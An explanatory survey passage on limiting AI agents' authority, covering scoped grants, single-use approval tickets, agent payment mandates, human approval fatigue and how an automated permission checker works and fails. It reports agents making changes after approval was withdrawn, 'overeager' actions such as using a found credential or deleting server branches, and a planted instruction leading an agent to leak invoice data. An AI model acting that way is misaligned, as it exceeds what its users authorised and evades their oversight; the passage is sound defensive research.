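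PAuth also requires the services to change. Each one has to run a language model on every task, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 in the tests. Each also sees the full text of the request, so Chase would learn that its customer has a Citi card and how the payment relates to the card's balance. A company could instead run a trusted intermediary that checks calls for ordinary websites, but that intermediary would hold the user's broad OAuth tokens.

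### Tasks with no smallest grant

All these methods aim for the least authority a task requires, which assumes that a single least grant exists. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents choose unnecessarily powerful skills, builds in this assumption by giving every skill a privilege level from 0 to 4 and ensuring that each task has only one lowest level that works. Xu used the tables Microsoft and Google publish to examine how often real permission systems have this property.

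Xu compares grants by their footprint, the full set of operations they allow. If A(F) is the footprint of grant F, then F is no larger than G when

A(F) ⊆ A(G)

Sometimes neither footprint contains the other. Suppose an agent has to manage application registrations through Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services. Two grants would allow this, and removing a permission from either would leave the task impossible:

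| Grant | Endpoints it reaches | Endpoints that can change something |
|---|---|---|
| `Application.ReadWrite.All` | 243 | 153 |
| `AppRegistration.Create` with `Directory.Read.All` | 297 | 20 |

An endpoint is an address in the interface where a program can perform an operation. The first grant reaches fewer endpoints, but more than seven times as many of them can make changes. A company worried about damage would choose the second grant, while one worried about confidential data might choose the first. The published table can't settle which grant is better, because that depends on which harm the principal considers worse. MiniScope's cost formula counts methods regardless of what they do, so it would favour the first grant, and the user wouldn't be told there was a choice.

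Xu found no single smallest grant for 29.8% to 33.3% of Microsoft Graph tasks, depending on the type of access, though the highest figure is based on only 24 tasks. For tasks built around Google's resources, such as calendars or files, the rate was 3.2%. Google divides its permissions more finely within each service, so there are fewer cases where two broad permissions both cover the task but differ in what else they allow. A provider could remove any such case by adding a permission that covers only the overlap, though some of these permissions would span unrelated services and make little sense as products.

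Choosing a grant can be easy even when no single one is smallest. To list and create certain permission grants in Microsoft Graph, an app can use one permission that reaches 11 endpoints or another that reaches 355. Each allows something the other doesn't, so neither is strictly smaller, but most administrators would prefer the one with 11. Both are at level 4 on Microsoft's own privilege scale, so the scale would not help them choose.

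Current models are good at avoiding plainly excessive grants and worse at choosing among the remaining ones. Xu gave six frontier models lists of sufficient grants for Microsoft tasks and asked for the one with the least extra authority. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they chose a minimal grant, meaning one that contains no smaller sufficient grant. But Xu also compared the grants on four risk measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services reached and whether the grant includes administrative functions. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. In a separate test where every option was minimal, the models chose the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time, and 79.9% when told how many operations each grant allowed. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, and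 the operation counts would probably help that person too.

Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the published tables, for example by grouping all the methods for one type of resource. The percentages therefore describe Microsoft's and Google's permission systems. If real agents mostly perform simple tasks with well-designed permissions, they will run into the problem less often.

### Asking one step at a time

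An agent could also skip the estimate and request authority as each step comes up. But a series of small requests, each reasonable by itself, could add up to more authority than a single well-chosen grant would give, as the hypothetical plan with scopes A, B and C shows.

Xu tested the possibility on 23,448 artificial workflows, each consisting of two to eight methods from the same Google API. A simple program took the narrowest available permission at every step of each workflow. In 98.8% to 99.5% of workflows, it ended with the smallest authority that would have covered the whole workflow. A program that deliberately took the widest of the minimal options at each step exceeded that amount in only 5.5% of workflows.

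For Google's permissions, then, finer grants need not lead to a larger total. The main advantage of a good advance estimate is that it saves requests. If the agent asks step by step instead, it never receives authority for steps it doesn't take, and nobody has to predict which files a repair will involve. But if it completes every step and nobody revokes each permission after use, it finishes with as much authority as a perfect session scope would have given it at the start.

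This evidence is narrower than the number of workflows suggests. Xu drew the methods at random, never combined services, and could not run the test on Microsoft Graph, where competing minimal grants are roughly ten times as common. The program was also given the exact method each step required, while an agent may ask for the wrong thing.

Portico's results support combining the two approaches, since its agent completed far more tasks when it could ask to extend a narrow initial grant. For the failing build, the user could grant read access to the repository at the start, because the agent will certainly need it, and decide on write access to particular files once the agent has found the fault.

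## How does a permission for a single action work?

Someone approves a single action after the agent has proposed it, so they don't have to forecast the whole task. Suppose the GitHub assistant has repaired the build on a separate branch, `fix-build`, and a maintainer has merged the repair. The assistant's next step is to delete the leftover branch, but its token doesn't allow deletions, so it needs a per-action ticket.

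### A ticket for deleting one branch

The ticket's life has five steps:

1. The assistant proposes a tool call that would delete `fix-build`.
2. Ordinary code around the model turns the call into a ticket that records the exact operation and target.
3. A person or a permission checker approves the ticket.
4. The assistant presents the ticket, and the service that holds the repository compares it with the request and with the current state of the branch.
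5. The service deletes the branch and marks the ticket as spent in the same operation.

Each entry on the ticket rules out a different mistake. (A commit, in Git, is a saved version of the code. Git computes its identifier from the contents, so different work has a different identifier.)

| Entry | For this deletion | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The repair assistant | Another agent using the ticket |
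| Operation | Delete a branch | Overwriting the branch instead |
| Target | `fix-build` in this repository | Deleting `main`, or a branch of the same name elsewhere |
| Expected state | The branch still ends at commit `4e1b90c` | Deleting work that a colleague added after the approval |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after approval | Use of an approval that everyone has forgotten |
| Identifier, valid once | Ticket 318 | A second deletion under the same approval |

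Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes the action itself with four fields:

c = (id, target, op, digest)

The digest is a short fingerprint of the values in the request. If a payment rises from $45 to $450, the digest changes and the approval no longer matches.

Several products have left out entries like these. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, had published and fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. In one OpenClaw flaw, choosing "Allow Always" for an exact command also allowed the same program to run with other arguments. In another, an approval for one machine worked on a second machine. In the remaining five of the 17, the approval still applied after something had changed,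 such as when someone rewrote a script the user had approved running. Thirteen of the 17 flaws come from OpenClaw, so we can't tell from this collection how common such flaws are across products.

### The gap between approval and execution

Suppose the maintainer approves the deletion at 3:00 p.m. and a colleague adds new work to `fix-build` at 3:05. If the assistant acts at 3:08 and the service checks only whether an approval exists, the new work is deleted too. The maintainer might also have withdrawn the approval in those eight minutes.

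Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, in which the service checks the approval and makes the change in one indivisible step. The name comes from databases, where a commit is the moment a change becomes permanent. Checking just beforehand is not enough. In one test with separate approval and data services, software that rechecked both before writing still made the change every time the approval disappeared right after the check.

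The paper also tested whether agents notice on their own that they have lost authority. Five models worked on 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the experimenter withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task by making a change it no longer had authority to make.

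| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests under its cybersecurity rules.)

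The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 cases they could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. The notices worked well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6, the only model that used it regularly.

In some software, even a perfectly attentive model can't stop an action that has lost its authority while waiting to run. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, pauses for approval and then runs the approved call without consulting the model again or rechecking the approval. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, it carried out all 28 changes that had lost their authority during the pause. With a check at execution, the service refused all 28.

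That refusal rate follows from the design. The check also allowed every legitimate change in the 18 tasks when nothing had been altered. In a separate coding test, the service refused to publish to the production system after the approval was gone. In 11 of 12 runs, the three strongest models then published to a staging system, as instructed, using a separate permission. The whole process took about 50 milliseconds, and the checking software added less than a millisecond on average compared with a simpler checker, a negligible delay next to the time a person needs to approve anything.

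A service must also find everything it needs in one approval. Suppose Ana approves deleting `fix-build` at its current commit, and a colleague then adds new work. Ben approves deleting the newer version but changes his mind. Ana's approval is still live, and Ben's matches the current commit. A program that looks for these two facts separately would find both and delete the branch, although nobody's standing approval covers the new work. Writing J for an approval and s for a condition, the correct rule is

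∃J ∀s: J satisfies s

and the faulty one is

∀s ∃J: J satisfies s

Santos-Grueiro demonstrates this error only in constructed cases, and none of the 17 published flaws is an example of it.

Approvals and repositories often belong to different services, which can't easily check an approval and make the change in one indivisible step. The approval service can instead issue a reservation, a short-lived, one-use permission that the repository service uses up as it makes the change. The approval service can't take the reservation back, so someone who withdraws their approval a moment later may be too late to stop the change. A shorter reservation reduces this risk but can expire before a legitimate request arrives. In a test on cloud servers, 3% to 5% of legitimate actions failed with reservations of 100 milliseconds, and none failed with reservations of one second.

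### Difficulties in practice

The expected state on a ticket can easily be too broad. If the ticket for `fix-build` required the whole repository to stay unchanged, any colleague's work on another branch would cause a false block. The agent's own work can also invalidate its tickets. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models requested two changes to the same record at once, and an approver accepted both. The first change altered the record, so the second approval no longer matched and the service refused the second change. When 16 programs tried to change one object at once, exactly one succeeded each time. A team of agents working on a shared object could therefore constantly need fresh approvals.

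The assistant can't always tell whether an action succeeded. For example, the connection may drop after it sends the deletion request but before a reply arrives. If the ticket counts as spent from the first attempt, a failure requires a new approval. If it counts as spent only once the reply arrives, the action may happen twice, which matters much more for a payment than for deleting a branch. The service can avoid both outcomes by marking the ticket as spent in the same step as it makes the change. The assistant can then resend the request, and a service that keeps the ticket's identifier can reply that it has already deleted the branch.

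One command can also have many effects. Deleting a branch on GitHub closes any open pull requests (proposals to merge the branch's changes) and can start automated workflows. The ticket could require that no pull request is open, but somebody has to think of that in advance. An approval to run a script is harder to limit, because it covers everything the script does. A digest of the script stops anyone from swapping its contents, but the script's effects may still depend on what it downloads.

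The approver, meanwhile, usually sees a summary of the act. Among the 17 flaws were an installation dialog in Cursor that hid part of a command and an approval message in OpenClaw that omitted some arguments. A precise ticket is little help if the person agreed to a different description. As with reports under command by negation, ordinary code should write the description, using the fields that the service will check. (How carefully people read such requests is a separate matter.)

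Single-action permissions can each be valid yet add up to something nobody would have approved as a whole, such as forty payments of $45. Surapani and colleagues favour deciding authority at each tool call over granting broad trust at the start, but they identify limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems. Single-action permissions therefore need a wider limit above them, such as a daily budget.

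### Amounts and payees in an OAuth request

Ordinary OAuth scopes have no place for details like those on the branch ticket. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, set out the extension that adds one, RFC 9396. An agent that wants to make a payment could send an ordinary scope:

```
scope=payments:create
```

With the extension, it can describe the payment instead (this version is simplified, since a real request would also identify the payee's account):

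```
authorization_details=[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "instructedAmount": {"amount": "45.00", "currency": "EUR"}
}]
```

The authorization server shows these details to the user and passes them to the payment service, which compares them with the payment the agent requests. If the server receives a type or field it doesn't recognise, it must refuse the request, so it can't silently ignore a limit. The user can also fill in some details while approving. For example, an agent may ask to read account information and let the user pick the accounts, which the server then adds to the grant. This resembles the powerbox, where choosing a file also gives permission to use it.

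The details can still grant more than a developer intends. If one entry in a request lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", it covers all four combinations. A developer who wants only to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries.

The extension also doesn't limit a permission to one use. In Lodderstedt and colleagues' example of a single payment, the token lasts an hour and comes with a refresh token, so the payment service has to make sure that the agent doesn't pay the same bill twice. There is also no standard way to tell whether one set of details allows less than another, because each service defines its own fields. To give a helper narrower authority than its own, an agent therefore needs code written for that type of request.

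A server can publish the names of the types it accepts, but the standard gives agents new to the service no way to look up which details each type requires. In *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi (2026) proposes a way to publish this information, along with an error message for requests that lack required details. The proposal was still a draft in June 2026.

### Buying shoes with the user present or away

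Payments are the most developed example of tickets for agents. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. According to FARIGATE, a vendor of software that checks these payments, early publicity described "intent", "cart" and "payment" mandates. Version 0.2 has two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what means. (A mandate here is a signed digital record, which can be much narrower than a blanket mandate.)

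Each kind can be closed (tied to one specific purchase) or open (setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find). AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* illustrates both with a pair of gold sneakers at $199.

If the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it. A trusted screen, which must not rely on a language model, shows the user the cart and the payment. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs two closed mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Both contain a digest of the merchant's cart, so neither works for any other purchase. The user's wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for that purchase. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against its cart before taking the money, and both sides produce signed receipts.

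If the user will be away, the screen shows conditions instead. In the example, the agent may buy one pair of that sneaker from a named merchant for up to $200, within an hour. The user signs open mandates containing these conditions and the agent's public key, which lets others verify the agent's signature. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them along with the open ones. The merchant and the wallet use ordinary code to check that the purchase meets the conditions, and they must reject any condition they don't recognize. An unsure merchant can ask for the user to return and approve the cart directly.

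The arrangement combines a session scope, set by the open mandates, with a ticket for one purchase, which the agent issues itself within that scope. An open mandate can also allow repeated payments, such as monthly payments for a year within a total budget, which makes it more like a standing grant.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent could still choose a poor product, but the conditions limit the loss. The single-use limit is less well protected because it relies on the agent's own software. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from using the same open mandate for another purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Wallets and payment networks may refuse overlapping purchases but don't have to. Santos-Grueiro's design gives stronger protection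 because the service itself marks the ticket as used.

### What each record proves in a dispute

| | User signed the cart | User signed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| User's approval covers | These shoes, this merchant, $199 | Acceptable shoes and merchants, at most $200, for one hour |
| Agent's signature covers | Nothing | The final cart and payment |
| Records can establish | The user approved this purchase | The purchase met conditions the user approved |
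| Records can't establish | That the user read the details | That the user would have chosen this purchase |

With a signed cart, if the user later denies agreeing to pay $199, the merchant can produce the user's approval of that exact price. If the merchant ships different shoes, the user can point to the merchant's signature on the cart. With signed conditions, the records would show that a $250 payment broke the conditions and that the wallet wrongly accepted it. But if the agent paid $199 while another permitted merchant was charging $150, the records would show only a valid purchase.

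Much also depends on how the agent turned the user's wishes into conditions. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The conditions in version 0.2 identify acceptable products by their codes, so the agent would have to decide which tickets count as near. If the agent includes distant seats and the user signs without noticing, the evidence favours the seller.

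Some wishes don't fit the standard conditions. A user who signs the sneaker cart can see its 30-day return policy, but the conditions AP2 defines don't cover return terms. They cover things like products, merchants, amounts and dates, although developers can add new types. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a customer approves a budget of under $3,000 for a holiday but not every choice within it. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms an agent accepts and stops riskier choices until a person approves them.

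How well a signature proves the user's consent depends on who made it. AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. A merchant that trusts the company can rely on that signature, but in a dispute between the user and the company, it proves only that the company recorded consent. A signature made with a credential from the user's bank would be stronger evidence, because the company doesn't control that credential.

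The records also start out with different parties. The merchant holds the checkout mandate, while the wallet, the network and the payment processor may hold the payment mandate. An investigator can match them through the digest of the cart, but AP2 doesn't specify how to retrieve them, how long to keep them or who should bear a loss. Card companies are working on part of this problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the customer authorised an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange that information today.

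## How much human attention does each grain need, and how good is it?

A signature on a shopping cart proves that the user approved the purchase, but not that they read the details, and the same is true of every ticket a person approves. Each request takes some attention, and people who answer many similar ones tend to give each less, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Replacing one standing grant with a hundred tickets therefore improves protection only if somebody reads them.

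People often ignored permission requests and security warnings before AI agents existed. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied Android phones, which at the time listed an app's permissions just before installation. Only 17% of their participants paid attention to the list. A year later, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and fraudulent sites, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. Certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites, which may be why people learned to ignore them.

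### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of how well people review an agent's requests. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode is a permission checker that replaces most of the prompts that ask users to approve individual actions. Anthropic wanted to know whether the checker was at least as safe as a typical user.

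Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to the checker. It published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures in this table follow from those:

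| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the checker blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the checker's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic did not report how the vendor chose when each tester would see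 it. Fatigue within a session also can't explain why the early rate was already so low.

The testers had little to lose, since the code was not theirs and damage to the test environment would not have affected them. Developers might read more carefully when their own project is at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and was about to make the checker its default setting. The study used only clearly dangerous commands, presumably the kind the checker detects best. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is hard to compare their overall accuracy with the checker's.

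### Why a rejection rate is not a detection rate

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests for single actions. They reject 39% of its plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. By itself it is a weak sign, because the rejection rate also depends on how many requests deserve to be rejected. Let b be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer turns down. The rejection rate is then

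bd + (1 − b)f

If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects 3%. If one in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who misses every harmful request but rejects 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they prefer a different tool, also rejects about 3%. The tester study is more informative because the researchers knew which request was harmful, so they could measure d directly.

The figure for plans has the same weakness, since people often send a plan back to change what will be built. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) asked 16 developers to review plans for two new features in a bookmark manager. They sorted the developers' 137 comments and requests into eight categories, such as asking for tests, correcting what the software should do, or changing how the plan was laid out. None of the categories concerned dangerous actions or excessive access, although these tasks gave little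 cause for such objections. Approval rates also differ between products. Felder and colleagues cite another coding tool whose users approved 82% of its plans.

A 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, because few would reject one they hadn't looked at. They might still miss a dangerous step, and nobody appears to have tested this by planting one.

### Smaller independent studies

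*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless without their history. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the user's restriction.

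The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
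| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information helped, but it roughly doubled the time each decision took. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain than that of supplying them. Compared with the plain log, the last prompt's plausible effect ranged from reducing harmful approvals by 20 percentage points to increasing them by 4. Neither fuller prompt worked well when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

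Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. Yan compared three arrangements:

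| | Approve every action | A model reviews first | Four standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Excess actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

In the middle group, the model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. When a checker passes doubtful cases to a person, the protection therefore depends entirely on that person's answer. In the group with standing rules, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them later as prompts, and they then approved two thirds of the excess actions.

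Not all of these approvals are misses, because a user who agrees to an unrequested but useful phone call has arguably authorised it. For example, 88% of the people who reviewed every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The third group's figures are also harder to compare, because Yan added people to it after random assignment had ended, and its members saw prompts only where their own rules called for them. The result was similar without the added people.

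Reviewers who had to decide on every request blocked 14% of the harmful or excessive actions in Anthropic's study, 45% in Hossain and colleagues' study with the simplest prompt, and 60% in Yan's. The studies involved different actions and people, but they also differed in how often bad requests appeared. Half of the requests were bad in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of 18 in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad request per session. People probably stay alert when every second or third request is bad. Harmful requests are presumably even rarer in everyday work, so Anthropic's 14% may be closer to normal behaviour, despite the artificial setting.

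Developers rate their own attention more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. Most reported looking harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so they may pay more attention than usual where it matters most.

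Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without much scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This is risky because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code they review afterwards.

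Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes to public GitHub projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. Their approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so they hadn't simply become more lenient. This pattern is what habituation would produce, but better code from the agents could explain some of the rise, since the study had no direct measure of code quality. It also examined code review rather than permission prompts.

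### Users widen the grants themselves

Many people respond to the burden by removing the prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking. Such commands can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic also reports that 5% had rules allowing any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing any program written in a language such as Python. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users, which would mean almost everyone with a rule had granted very broad authority, or only of users with rules, which would mean about half had.

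A rule that allows Python names only one program, but in Miller's terms this small permission gives the agent enormous authority, because a Python script can delete files or send them anywhere. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Also, 62% had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

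By then, a system designed around per-action tickets has become almost a blanket mandate, though nobody may have considered whether the agent should have one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of "always allow" buttons, which reduce fatigue by expanding what the user trusts without making the change obvious. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that without such a setting, "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

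The results can be harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' use of files, and traces 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave too little information, for example by showing the command `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do. Some cases involved both. We can't tell from reports of problems how often people turn off prompts without any harm, so these numbers describe how failures happen rather than how likely they are.

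Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what people want. Someone who approves the same kind of command twenty times may trust it, or may be tired or rushing to meet a deadline. Software that learns from past approvals, or offers to make them permanent, could grant lasting permission for commands the person approved only because they were tired or rushed.

According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from checking each request to watching the work and stepping in. This can catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it is too slow to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

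### How a permission checker works

An automatic reviewer can also save human attention by answering most of an agent's permission requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares five commercial agents and finds that such a reviewer is often their only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how its checker handles each tool call:

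1. Ordinary code immediately allows calls that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo through version control, and calls covered by the user's narrower allow-rules. It ignores rules known to be very broad, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. Every other call, such as a shell command or a web request, goes to a language model. The model answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
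3. If the first answer is to block, the model examines the same call again and writes out its reasoning before it decides.
4. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. (How agents respond to a block is a question of its own.) After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, which could persuade it that an action is safe, or the results that tools return, which could contain instructions planted in a web page. A separate program scans those results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

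Without this material, the checker can't tell whether an agent that tries to cancel a job the user never named looked up the job's name or made it up. Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

In a case from Anthropic's records, similar to the branch deletion discussed earlier, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete the branches on the server that matched a pattern. The checker should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion could not be undone. The default settings contain more than twenty rules about such actions, including bans on sending internal data to outsiders, disabling logs and pushing changes directly to the main branch.

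### What the error rates mean

Anthropic tested the checker on real tool calls by its own employees, on a small set of "overeager" actions, and on artificial attempts to steal data. An overeager action is one that an agent takes to help but that the user would not have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find.

| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data thefts missed, of 1,000 artificial cases |
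|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With both stages, the checker wrongly blocks about one harmless call in 250. The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false blocks, but it also lets through many dangerous actions that the first would have stopped. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because frequent false blocks would have made the checker tiresome to use.

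The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine actions out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a checker to recognise.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent might overwrite the branch's history. The checker has to decide how much authority those few words grant, and it sometimes treats a vague request or one earlier approval as permission for much more. Better instructions to the checker did not solve the problem without unacceptable trade-offs. Yan notes that outside researchers have also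 found misses when requests are deliberately ambiguous.

Whether a checker improves safety depends on what it replaces. Stopping five dangerous actions in six is a large gain for someone who has turned off all prompts, but Anthropic concedes that the checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's account of how three companies use the checker, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns it off when working on live systems and verifies each call by hand. For other work, the checker saves a lot of attention. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

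Anthropic also compared the two approaches in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, based on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker.

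This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems or had broad allow-rules that let dangerous commands run without a prompt. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode produced six seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 with the checker. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the harm was the same. Anthropic's figures are consistent with a real benefit, but they can't establish its size.

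### One mandate, one plan or a hundred tickets

The user studies give a rough estimate of the time each grain requires. Hossain and colleagues measured 16 seconds per decision for a simple prompt, so a hundred tickets would take 27 minutes. With their most effective prompt, the same tickets would take 55 minutes. Yan's participants judged simpler everyday actions and spent about eight seconds on each, or 13 minutes for a hundred.

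In a study by Felder and colleagues, participants took 8.2 minutes on average to review a plan with the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Reviews took 18 minutes with Waypoint, a tool that highlights a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on particular passages.

| | One blanket mandate | One plan | A hundred tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
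| Decisions | One, before anyone knows the tasks | One, plus any revisions | One hundred |
| Time for one task | None after the first decision | About 8 to 18 minutes | About 13 to 55 minutes |
| What the person can judge | The kind of access | The goal, the method and the expected steps | The exact operation and target |
| What can go wrong | Nobody looks at individual actions | The agent departs from the plan | The person stops reading |

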